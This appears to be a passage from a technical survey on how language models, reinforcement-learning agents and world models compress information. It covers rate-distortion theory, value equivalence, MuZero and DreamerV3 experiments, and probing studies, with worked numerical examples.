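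This comparison favours the models almost by construction. The human data contain categories and ratings but no vectors, so the distances come from a model's vector space, and k-means chooses its groups to make those distances small. Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, for an average squared distance of 0.25. If people pair 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 because those items have the same use, the average is 25. Both groupings give 1 bit, so the human one scores far worse, although it may be ideal for people's purposes. The result shows that human categories differ from the groups in the models' vectors, but not that people compress inefficiently by their own standard.

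Shani and colleagues also tracked an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model across 57 training checkpoints. Its agreement with human categories rose quickly over the first 100,000 training steps, then improved slowly while the best-matching layer moved from near the end of the network towards the middle. This resembles the early expansion and later reorganisation in OLMo2, but the measure is different.

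### Information that a one-word answer does not need

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so yes-or-no questions are a simple way to test whether a model discards information it doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that accept both pictures and text, and asked for a one-word reply on whether a particular object was present. One set of images showed computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes, and another consisted of photographs.

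The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a property of the image from either the model's internal vectors or its logits. Logits are the final scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three models, on the computer-generated scenes.

| What the probe received | Colour of the object (chance: 12%) | Size of the object (chance: 50%) | Average error in the number of other objects (baseline: 2.00) |
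|---|---|---|---|
| Internal vector at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" only | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 35 of the highest scores | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| About 500 of the highest scores | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| The same 500, with only the top 20 visible per reply | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |

The questions often mentioned the object's colour, as in "Is there a blue sphere?", so keeping it could help the model answer. Probes predicted properties mentioned in the question more accurately than other properties, but they could recover both. The internal vector also revealed the number of other objects fairly well, although no question concerned it. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained little information except about things that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image.

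Some companies let users see the 20 highest scores for each token, so a user could in principle use the leftover detail to learn things about an image that the answer does not mention. Probes given only those 20 scores beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries.

So much information survives partly because of how these networks are designed. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, instead of replacing what earlier layers produced, so information tends to persist unless a layer removes it. Removing it also does little to reduce the loss. When "yes" and "no" together have nearly all the probability, the scores of other tokens barely affect the loss, so training does little to make them uninformative.

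Fedzechkina and colleagues point to a more basic problem with applying the bottleneck here. The bottleneck defines an optimal representation for a stated Y, but a general-purpose model must handle targets nobody specifies in advance. For example, the user might next ask how many other objects there are. Information irrelevant to the first answer may be relevant later, so keeping it is not necessarily a failure to compress. A probe also shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it.

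### Why the results are compatible

Three studies measured different things, and their findings seem to conflict. Conklin and colleagues describe models that approach optimal compression, Shani and colleagues describe models that compress too much, and Fedzechkina and colleagues find that models keep a lot of information they do not need.

| | *Learning is Forgetting* | Shani and colleagues | Fedzechkina and colleagues |
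|---|---|---|---|
| Input X | Web text | Single nouns, alone or in a short sentence | An image and a question |
| Part of the model | Directions of vectors, averaged over all layers | Vectors at the input layer or the best-matching layer | Vectors at the best layer; final scores |
| Relevance variable Y | The next few tokens; preference labels | None; human categories and ratings serve as a comparison | Whether the object is present |
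| Method | Soft-entropy estimator | Clustering and similarity | Trained probes |

The soft-entropy estimator and a trained probe can give opposite results about how much information the same vectors carry. If two inputs produce vectors that differ by a very small angle, the estimator gives them almost the same shares and records hardly any information, but a probe trained on many examples can learn to use that difference. A model can thus group its inputs tightly by the features that matter most for the next token and still retain details of each input within the groups.

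Results also depend on which layer is measured. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy falls towards the middle of these networks and then rises again. Vectors near the lowest point captured meaning poorly and depended heavily on the particular words in the text. Meaning became clearer as entropy rose again, whereas earlier work had placed the best representations in the compressed middle layers. An average over all layers, as in *Learning is Forgetting*, hides this pattern, and a study that picks the best layer for one purpose may miss information in other layers.

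Conklin and colleagues found that their ratio predicted benchmark scores, whereas Shani and colleagues found no significant link between their own efficiency score and a knowledge test in 13 models (correlation −0.20). This apparent disagreement may reflect sample size. With 13 models, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so Shani and colleagues could easily have missed a link as strong as the 0.52 in the larger study. The two scores also measure different things, so the smaller study would not be a replication even with more models.

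All three studies used models whose internal vectors were accessible. Shani and colleagues note that this excluded closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude, and their largest model had 72 billion parameters. It is therefore unknown whether the largest commercial models follow the same pattern.

Researchers could test whether the compression phase discards information by training probes on OLMo2 at the peak of its estimated rate and again at the end of training. They would test how well the probes recover details of the text that help predict what follows, and details that have little bearing on it. If the probes did equally well at both points, the compression phase would be a rearrangement of the model's vectors. If the later probes did worse only on the less relevant details, the model would be discarding information according to its objective.

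## Theory of agents that learn a simplified model of their environment

Theories of limited agents usually add an explicit penalty for the information an agent keeps, whereas language model training does not. Some theories penalize the mutual information between the agent's observations and its actions, and others limit how much the agent learns about its environment.

### Policies with a price on information

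A policy is a channel. Its input X is the state and its output, in the place of Z, is the action A. The mutual information I(X;A) is zero if the agent does the same thing everywhere, and it grows as the action depends more closely on the state. A limited agent then has to maximise

average reward − λ · I(X;A)

where λ is the price of one bit in units of reward. Futrell (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production*, gives the solution for costs. For a reward r(x,a) it becomes

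π(a|x) = p(a) · 2^(r(x,a)/λ) / N(x).

This is the rate-distortion solution with lost reward as the distortion. The factor p(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all states, which Futrell interprets as habit. The other factor gives more weight to actions with high reward in the current state.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner often passes a junction where the dust lies to the left on 80% of visits and to the right on the other 20%. Its sensors always show which side the dust is on, and a correct turn earns 1 point.

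| Price of a bit (points) | Visits on which it turns left | Chance of turning right when the dust is there | Average reward | Rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 89% | 51% | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 75% | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 1 | 0.72 |

With an information penalty of 0.25 per bit, the reward factor favours the correct turn by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Habit favours left by 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. When the dust is on the right, the combined odds of turning right are about 3 to 1, so the robot turns the wrong way on about a quarter of those visits. It turns the wrong way on only about 1% of visits when the dust is on the left.

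The economist Christopher A. Sims introduced this idea to economics as rational inattention. (He is not Chris R. Sims, the psychologist who studied identification experiments.) Futrell explains that an agent may ignore some information because attending to it would take more effort than it is worth. The robot does this when the penalty for each bit is half a point or more.

Mutual information is only one possible measure of an agent's effort. Futrell supports using it partly by citing Hick's law, the finding that the time people take to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Choosing reliably among 8 equally common actions takes 3 bits, and among 16 it takes 4. But mutual information does not measure how much computation a choice takes. The answer to whether White can force a win from a given chess position contains at most 1 bit, yet finding it can take an enormous search.

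Acting over many steps complicates the theory further. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, note that the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the loss function changes whenever the policy does. The policy also affects which states the agent encounters, and therefore p(x). They add that these methods lack a principled way to decide what to explore. A compressed policy also contains no explicit prediction of an action's consequences. Theorists therefore have to compress the world model itself to find out how much a limited agent must know about its environment.

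### Models that give the right values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a wrong model is good enough for planning. A model here consists of a reward r(x,a) for each state and action, and a probability p(x′|x,a) for each state x′ that may follow. An agent uses it to look one step ahead. Given any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator of a policy π returns a new function:

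T_π v(x) = the average of r(x,a) + γ · v(x′)

The average is over the actions that π selects and the states that follow, and γ discounts future rewards. Applying the operator repeatedly, from any starting function, converges to the true value of each state under π.

Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if the Bellman operator T_π maps v to the same function in both, for every π in Π and every v in V. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that needs only a set of policies. A model is proper value equivalent to the environment if every policy in the set has the same value function in both.

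For example, suppose the robot can leave its dock by door 1 or door 2. It then cleans whichever room it reaches, and the run ends. The study holds 10 grams of dust, the bedroom 6 and the bathroom 2. The robot earns a point for each gram it cleans, and γ is 0.9.

| | Real flat | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 leads to | Bedroom, always | Study 50%, bathroom 50% |
| Door 2 leads to | Study 25%, bathroom 75% | Bedroom 50%, bathroom 50% |
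| Value of door 1 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.9 × (5 + 1) = 5.4 |
| Value of door 2 | 0.9 × (2.5 + 1.5) = 3.6 | 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 3.6 |

The model is wrong about where both doors lead, but it gives the correct value for each door, and so for any policy that picks between them, including one that picks at random. A robot that plans with this model takes door 1, which is the best choice in the real flat. The model is proper value equivalent to the flat with respect to every policy.

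The model makes false predictions as well as omitting detail. The robot would expect door 1 never to lead to the bedroom, although it leads nowhere else. Planning still works despite this error because it depends only on the average yield. If the owner also cared about how much the result varied from day to day, the model would be misleading, because door 1 actually yields exactly 6 grams every time.

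### Why more policies and functions leave fewer acceptable models

Each function in V constrains the model. The three probabilities for door 1 must add up to 1, so only two can be chosen freely. Requiring the right average amount of dust removes one more free choice, leaving a family of models in which the study and the bathroom are equally likely and the bedroom has the remaining probability. The truth, with the study and the bathroom both at 0%, and the robot's model, with both at 50%, are at opposite ends of this family.

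Now suppose the owner may also send the robot to the bedroom to run an air filter, for 1 point. For this job, the true values of doors 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0, but the robot's model gives 0 and 0.45, so the robot would take door 2, which never leads to the bedroom. Requiring correct values for both jobs rules out this model and every other model except the one with the true probabilities for both doors.

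Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 a general limit on how many free numbers remain in a model as it is matched on more policies and functions. With n states and k possible actions, a full table of transitions has (n − 1)·n·k free numbers. After the model has been matched on i independent policies and j independent functions, at most n·(n·k − i·j) remain. For 10 states and 4 actions, the full table has 360 free numbers. Matching on four policies, one for each action, and five functions leaves at most 200, and matching on the same policies and ten functions leaves none. The limit depends on the product of i and j because a function constrains the model only on actions that some policy takes. In this example, each new function lowers the limit by 40 with four policies but by only 10 with one.

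A model that is right about two functions is also right about any weighted sum of them, so matching a few well-chosen functions can be enough to match a whole family. A model that is right for all policies and all functions must be the true model, so no model can meet this requirement if the agent has too little capacity to represent the true one.

Proper value equivalence requires a model to match only the values that policies have under the actual reward. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2021 that several models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and that the best policy in any of them is also best in the environment. A model may predict anything about a part of the state that never affects value, such as the colour of the walls. In a test on a small grid of rooms, one model that met the requirement contained many diagonal moves that the real grid did not allow, although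 every policy had the right value.

This guarantee holds if the model matches the environment for all deterministic policies, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, since that one might be the only optimal policy. So the class of models stays large because the reward is fixed. An agent that must serve many rewards needs a more accurate model, and for some such agents, theorists can recover the environment from the policy.

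Value equivalence is most useful when the agent cannot represent everything. Grimm and colleagues tested this by collecting experience with random actions and training two kinds of model under the same capacity limit. One kind learned by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. The other learned to match Bellman updates. They planned with each model and ran the resulting policy in the real environment, which was a grid of rooms, a game of catching a falling object, or a pole balanced on a cart. The models trained for value equivalence did better, most clearly when capacity was tightest.

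As with any lossy code, the information a simplified model keeps depends on its loss function. Maximum likelihood penalizes errors about any transition, whether or not the transition affects reward. Grimm and colleagues proved that it can select an inexact model even when the agent could have represented a value-equivalent one.

### Choosing what to learn

So far the agent has had its model trained for it on a fixed set of experience. An agent that explores has to decide what is worth finding out. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat this decision as a rate-distortion problem:

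- The source X is the environment itself, which is random from the agent's point of view because the agent does not know which environment it is in. Its beliefs supply the probabilities.
- The code Z is a simplified environment.
- The distortion is the squared error in value from using the simplified environment. In one version it is the largest error in any Bellman update over the chosen policies and functions. In another it is the largest error in the value of any action, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards.

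The rate is then the number of bits the agent has to learn about the real environment to identify the simplified one. It cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which is the number of bits needed to identify the real environment exactly.

A small variant of one of their examples shows how much less an agent can learn and still do well. A robot faces ten choices between left and right, with each direction equally likely to be correct, and the correct answer to choice n is worth 1/n points. Learning all ten answers takes 10 bits and earns 2.93 points. Learning the first three and guessing the rest takes 3 bits and earns 2.38 points on average, or 81% as much. However, many small stakes can add up. With a thousand choices worth 1/n each, learning the first three answers and guessing the rest would earn only 62% of the maximum on average, while guessing everything would earn 50%.

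Their algorithm, value-equivalent sampling, modifies a standard method called posterior sampling. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, works out the best policy for it, follows that policy for an episode (a run of fixed length) and updates its beliefs with what happened. Value-equivalent sampling adds a compression step, so that each episode goes as follows:

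1. Using its current beliefs, the agent computes the mapping from possible environments to simplified ones that keeps the fewest bits while holding the average distortion to D.
2. It draws a possible environment from its beliefs.
3. It passes this environment through the mapping to get a simplified one.
4. It follows the best policy for the simplified environment for one episode.
5. It updates its beliefs and starts again.

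Both methods explore because different draws lead to different policies. Under posterior sampling, the agent keeps exploring while it is uncertain about any detail that could affect the best policy, however little is at stake. The compression step maps possible environments that differ only in details that matter little for reward to the same simplified environment, so those details no longer change what the agent does. In the ten-choice example with a loose limit on distortion, the robot would stop testing the answers worth a tenth of a point. It would also recompute the mapping in every episode, so its target can change as its beliefs become more precise.

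Arumugam and Van Roy also proved that shrinking the set of policies or functions never raises the rate, which expresses in bits the earlier result about classes of models. With the second version of the distortion and D = 0, the simplified environment depends on the real environment only through the real environment's optimal action values, so those values act as an information bottleneck between the real environment and the agent's target.

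### What the bounds guarantee at a capacity of R bits

Regret is the reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy for the true environment, added up over all episodes. For an agent that can acquire and retain only R bits about its environment, Arumugam and Van Roy proved that the average regret over K episodes of T steps is at most

√(Γ · K · R) + 2K(T + 1) · √D(R).

D(R) is the smallest distortion possible with R bits, given the agent's initial beliefs. The information ratio is the square of the agent's expected regret in an episode, measured against its simplified target, divided by the information it gains about that target. Γ is an upper limit on this ratio, so a low Γ means that the agent learns a lot relative to the reward it gives up.

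The left-hand term is the loss from learning. It grows with the square root of K, so the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The right-hand term is the loss from simplifying the target, which stays the same per episode however long the agent runs. Suppose T is 10, each step earns at most 1 point and Γ is 100 per bit. One agent learns 20 bits and has a typical value error, √D(R), of 0.05, while another learns 200 bits and has an error of 0.005.

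| Episodes | Limit on regret per episode, 20 bits | Limit on regret per episode, 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.57 | No guarantee (above the maximum of 10) |
| 10,000 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.14 | 0.25 |

The simpler target has the better guarantee for a short run, but the more detailed target has the better one for a long run. The best amount of detail therefore depends on the agent's goal and how long it has to use what it learns. The guarantees are upper limits on loss, so the actual losses could be much smaller and could rank the two agents differently.

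The proof assumes that some finite Γ holds in every episode. Arumugam and Van Roy leave proving this to future work, and their paper contains no experiments. They also propose a version in which the simplified environment has fewer states than the real one. They conjecture that its bound would depend on the number of simplified states rather than the number of real states, which could be infinite.

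### From ideal learners to trained agents

The distortion measure depends on the values of actions, which the agent cannot know before it knows the environment, so the algorithm works from the agent's beliefs instead. For each environment that might be the real one, the agent can compute what every action would be worth there, and it uses these values to decide how to compress. This requires beliefs that give the true environment some probability, and a description of reward that will not change. For example, a robot that had learned only where the dust is would have to explore the flat again when its owner installed the air filter.

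The first version of the regret bound requires a set that contains every deterministic policy and all of their value functions, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that saves bits by considering only the few policies it is likely to use. Grimm and colleagues suggest a more practical source of restrictions, the agent's own limits. If an agent can only represent values that are weighted sums of certain features, a model that is right about those features is as useful to it as the true one.

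The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, where each action leads to one definite next state, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sets of transitions. Identifying one of them takes only 133 bits, but the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, applied exactly, would need a row for each of the 10⁴⁰ possibilities, and value-equivalent sampling would have to run it again in every episode. The agent also has to keep beliefs about the full environment to compress them. As written, value-equivalent sampling limits how much the agent aims to learn, but not the memory or computing power it uses. Arumugam and Van Roy list the representation of uncertainty, the computation of the rate-distortion function and the planning step as barriers to using the method on complex tasks.

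Sampling makes the calculation feasible in small problems. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, describe a method that draws a number of environments from the agent's beliefs and runs Blahut–Arimoto on only those. They tried it on a choice among three options, with beliefs about their rewards centred on −1, 0 and 1. When the penalty on information was low, the agent behaved as in posterior sampling. With a moderate penalty it always chose the best option, and with a very high one it chose almost at random.

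Random choice cannot be optimal there, because always choosing the option with the best average reward also uses no information about the particular environment, and it earns 1 on average instead of 0. The agent probably chose randomly because its algorithm stopped too soon. The algorithm starts from equal probabilities. At the highest penalty on information that Arumugam and colleagues tried, 10,000, each pass multiplies the odds of the best option over the worst by only about 1.0002, so a thousand passes would raise them from 1 to about 1.22. Arumugam and colleagues warn that defining an objective does not show how hard it is to optimise.

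The theorems apply to a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly and solves each compression problem exactly. Most current agents are neural networks trained by gradient descent. Their weights are not a set of beliefs over environments, and their loss usually has no term for the rate. Grimm and colleagues argue that the loss used to train the game-playing program MuZero limits its error in value equivalence, but only for the policy it is currently using. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires value equivalence for every deterministic policy.

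Value equivalence also gives an agent no reason to simplify its model, since the true model satisfies it for every set of policies and functions. The theory establishes which details an agent can safely get wrong. Whether a trained network does get them wrong depends on its capacity, the rest of its training objective, and which of the many acceptable models gradient descent reaches first.

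## Experiments on the world models of trained agents

Several research groups have examined the world models of agents that play video games or control simulated robots. These environments are small, and the results may not carry over to agents that do office work or browse the internet. But the software holds the true state of the environment at every moment, so experimenters can compare it with the agent's internal state. Most of these agents are of two types, which differ in what their world models are trained to predict.

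### Predicting pixels or predicting rewards

Agents of the Dreamer family learn a model that reconstructs what they see, and then train their policy on experience generated by the model. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, write out the training objective of one member, DreamerV3. If X is the observation, Z the model's state and r the reward, training minimises the average of

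−log p(x|z) − log p(r|z) + β · D_KL[p(z | x, past) ‖ p(z | past)]

where "past" stands for the previous state and action. (The reward term also covers a signal for whether the run continues.) The term −log p(x|z) penalises a poor reconstruction of the picture, and −log p(r|z) penalises a poor prediction of the reward. The divergence measures how many bits the new observation adds to what the model could already predict. The weight β sets the price of those bits, so here a larger β means more compression.

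A model trained to reconstruct images benefits from keeping a feature roughly in proportion to the number of pixels the feature changes. Suppose a ball covers 4 pixels of the picture and an animated banner covers 400, and both vary equally. Under squared-error loss, the optimal division of capacity gives the banner ½ log₂ 100, or 3.3, more bits than the ball, even if only the ball affects the score. The reward term favors the ball, but it covers one number while the reconstruction term covers thousands of pixels. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, point out that standard benchmarks often hide this mismatch because their backgrounds stand still and the objects that matter fill most of the picture.

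MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns without reconstructing anything. It encodes the current observation as an internal state, and then steps this state forward through a sequence of actions that the agent really took. At each step, training compares three predictions with a target:

- the reward, with the reward the agent received;
- the value, with the rewards over the next several steps plus an estimate of what follows;
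- the policy, with how often the program's own search tried each action.

| | DreamerV3 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for dropping a decorative detail | Grows with the pixels it changes | None |
| Loss for dropping a tiny object that decides the reward | A few pixels, plus the reward term | Errors in reward, value and policy |
| Price of keeping extra information | β for each bit the model could not predict | None |

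*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a model can reconstruct pixels badly and still be good for making decisions, while a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it misses the structure that determines the reward. MuZero's loss allows a model to leave out details that don't matter for decisions, but doesn't require it to.

### How MuZero plans with an inaccurate model

Training on rewards and values should push a model towards value equivalence, meaning that it gives the same values as the real environment. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how close MuZero's model comes to this. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In all three, the same action in the same state always has the same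 result. The researchers compared the total discounted reward that a sequence of actions earns from a given state in the real game with the total that the model predicted.

The researchers first tested the models on the policy that had collected the training data, where they should be most accurate. The error was close to zero for the shortest sequences but grew steadily with length over the range used in training, which was up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the agents' own behaviour.

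The researchers then scored every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 in total, since the cart can only go left or right) and of four actions in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error about it. They also tested each model on the same agent's policies from other stages of training. Every model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later and better policies. This limits planning, because a search can find a better policy only if the model gives it a higher value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

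Even so, MuZero with planning did much better than its policy network alone throughout training. The value network, which the search also uses, may explain some of this gain. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. They then compared a search guided by the policy network with one that treated all actions alike.

| | Search that treats all actions alike | Search guided by the policy network |
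|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, far below a search with the real game's rules | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy alone |

The guidance comes from the rule by which the search picks the next action to simulate. It chooses the action with the highest

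Q(z,a) + c · π(a|z) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q is the value found for the action so far, π(a|z) is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the number of simulations so far, N(a) is the number that tried this action, and c is about 1.25. Suppose that all 100 simulations so far have tried one action, which has a probability of 97% and a value of 0.8. Its score is about 0.92. An untried action with a probability of 1% scores only about 0.13 (counting its unknown value as 0), so the search passes it over. With a probability of 25%, it would score about 3.1 and the search would try it next.

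The policy network learns to imitate the agent's existing behavior, which is also what the model predicts most accurately. The rule therefore keeps the search among actions whose values the model predicts well. He and colleagues checked this in Cart Pole, where the simulated sequences had smaller value errors when the policy network guided the search. They suggest that the model may help mainly by giving MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies, since the planning gains that depend on the model's accuracy were limited.

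Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, report that planning can correct the model's inaccuracies, and that the model learned better internal states in two board games than in three Atari games. To inspect those states, they also trained the model to reconstruct its observations, which gave their agents an incentive, absent from ordinary MuZero's training, to keep details of the observation.

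### Reusing the model for another goal

He and colleagues changed the policy but never the reward, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about reuse. But a new reward usually calls for a new policy, and the models were least accurate about behaviour that the old reward had not encouraged. If the vacuum cleaner with the air filter had learned such a model from the dust reward alone, it would have little experience of the clean bedroom. Its search would favour its dust-collecting routes, and its model would not predict the new reward. The robot could learn to predict it, but only from whatever its internal state happened to retain about the bedroom.

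*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) states that policies and value functions are tied to their reward functions and are hard to use for new tasks without more data. Agents trained for many goals differ because each new goal narrows the range of world models that fit them.

A model can also be trained on a broader signal than a single reward. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Hamrick (2023) studied agents that explored a survival game and two sets of robot-arm tasks without an assigned task, then had to earn new rewards. Agents with a model did better than comparable model-free agents, and both the model and the policy learned during exploration contributed. This supports the idea that exploration produces reusable models, although the comparison with model-free agents does not show how a model trained on a single reward would have done.

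### How many dimensions a training signal installs

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested more directly how much of the world a training signal puts into a model. The controlled experiments used artificial environments in which the variables that matter for the task are known in advance. The three questions are whether anything in training could identify a variable, whether the variable ends up in the model's state, and which source of information put it there.

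In the main experiment, the task state was four slowly changing numbers. A fixed formula turned them into a 64-by-64-pixel image, which also contained a distractor that varied much more. The numbers were easy to read from the image, so a model whose internal state lacked them had failed to keep them. Vakalis trained DreamerV3-type models and then fitted a probe to predict the four numbers from the internal state. The score was R², the share of the variation in the numbers that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

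A model trained to reconstruct the picture and predict one value, a weighted sum of the four numbers, scored 0.10. A model trained to predict all four scored 0.765. The single target still had an effect, since the probe recovered the weighted sum with an R² of 0.49. When the single target depended on the distractor instead, the model kept the distractor (0.87). The first two models also differed in how they encoded the target and in the part of the network that predicted it, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the number of targets caused the gap in their scores.

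Vakalis therefore kept the network the same and varied only the number of independent targets, which she calls the supervision rank. A target that is a weighted sum of the others does not count, so predicting the dust in a room, the battery charge and their sum has a rank of 2. The table shows the results, averaged over three training runs, when the targets went through the part of the network that predicts value.

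| Independent targets | Dimensions of the task state that the model learned | R² for the whole task state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.55 |

Giving a single target more weight in the loss did not add a dimension, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. Grimm and colleagues proved that each independent function a model must get right narrows the set of acceptable models. In this experiment, each independent target also changed what a trained network stored. The one-to-one match between targets and dimensions is partly a product of the design, because every target was a linear sum. A reward that depends nonlinearly on the state could constrain several dimensions at once.

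Limited capacity does not seem to explain the missing dimensions. In a separate synthetic test, the number of dimensions stopped rising once it reached the number of independent targets, even when the state was several times wider than needed. Rate-distortion theory would predict missing dimensions if bits were scarce, or if the objective penalized them as DreamerV3's does. Vakalis did not vary that penalty.

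Models could learn what mattered from reconstruction, without reward, when the observations already showed it. In another environment, each observation showed all four numbers, without the competing distractor. Models learned all four whether they were trained on reconstruction alone, with one value target or with a full set of targets. In every paired run, the model with one target earned at least 90% as much reward as the model with the full set. A model could also remember a cue that it had seen only briefly, though less well as time passed, or infer a hidden property such as friction from how things moved. The targets affected only whether a model learned information that it did not get in these ways.

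Models did not always learn a variable that they could have inferred from their data. In another environment, each episode had its own coefficient that governed how strongly one signal depended on its previous value. No single frame revealed the coefficient, but a simple calculation on successive frames recovered it with an R² of 0.81. Vakalis trained five models to predict the next token, and the probes recovered the coefficient no better than chance in any of them. Using the coefficient would have reduced the loss on that signal, one of seven, by about 0.06 bits per token, or between 0.32% and 0.35% of the total loss. When she added a target that required the same network to predict the coefficient, one run learned it with an R² of 0.78. A second run only memorised its training examples until she raised the weight of the new target tenfold.

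This resembles the thresholds in the information bottleneck, below which encoding a weakly relevant feature takes more bits than its relevance justifies. It could also be a failure of learning, in which the potential reduction in loss was too small to guide gradient descent. The size of the reduction can't be the whole explanation, since language models learn rare facts that each reduce the average loss far less. Vakalis did this exploratory analysis after a planned test failed to find the coefficient.

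The remaining experiments concerned a variable that the model could obtain either from a single frame or from changes over time. Vakalis predicted before training that the model would rely on whichever source it would perform worse without. It relied on the single frame in every case, even in the setting where losing the other source would have worsened its performance more. At a borderline setting, the information from changes over time became readable in nine of 20 independent training runs. The training objective alone therefore does not determine what a world model contains.

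### Filtering out irrelevant input

The distractor in Vakalis's pictures took up space in the model because reconstruction rewarded keeping it. Islam and Huber's system, TaskSense, tries to prevent this by filtering each picture before DreamerV3 encodes it. The filter divides the picture into 64 squares and uses the model's previous state to decide how much of each square to let through. The model then reconstructs only the filtered picture. A penalty on the amount let through keeps the filter selective. To stop the filter from blanking out everything, the system must also predict the agent's last action from the change between two successive filtered pictures.

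The experiments compared TaskSense with DreamerV3 on six simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. The background was either plain or a photographic image that changed at random at every step. A random background adds an especially large penalty for DreamerV3, because its objective penalizes every bit that the model could not predict.

| Average score | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, changing | DreamerV3, changing |
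|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| All six tasks | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

With the changing background, TaskSense scored higher than DreamerV3 on every task and 23% higher on average. With the plain background, its average was 9% lower, mostly because of Walker Run and Cheetah Run. Islam and Huber describe this as matching DreamerV3, which overstates the result for those two tasks. With little to ignore, the filter probably removed something useful. In Cheetah Run, for example, it focused on the animal's legs and suppressed its torso. TaskSense also scored higher on Walker Run with the changing background than with the plain one, which suggests that scores vary a good deal between training runs.

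Islam and Huber acknowledge a weakness in its definition of relevance. The filter learns to keep whatever helps predict the agent's actions, which may differ from what determines the reward. A vacuum cleaner could infer from the walls that it had just turned left, so the action-prediction objective would not train the filter to keep information about dust, even if the reward depended on it.

Feng and colleagues trained a mask over DreamerV3's state to keep as few coordinates as possible while preserving the ability to predict rewards. The policy sees only the coordinates the mask keeps. The agent also runs its own experiments, such as lifting cubes of different weights, to find out which features matter. In a simulated block-stacking task, the remaining coordinates matched the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper almost one to one. The masked state omitted the size of the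 cubes, as an efficient code would if the size never changed. It also omitted whether the gripper was open, which a robot presumably needs to know to stack cubes. Feng and colleagues attribute the second omission to a limitation of their training method.

Compression helped with new tasks here. When the agent moved to tasks it had not trained on, such as opening a door after learning to unlock one, removing the mask lowered performance more than removing any other part of the world-model objective. But most of the new tasks reused objects or skills from the old ones, and the method could add coordinates when a task needed them. Neither advantage would help the vacuum cleaner if it had already discarded a feature that a new goal required.

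### What a probe shows about use

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two models that predict the next frame of an Atari game. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols from a list of 512, which is at most 144 bits, and predicts the symbols with a transformer, the type of network that language models use. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces a frame by removing noise in steps. The table gives the best R² of a linear probe for Breakout.

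| What the probe received | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

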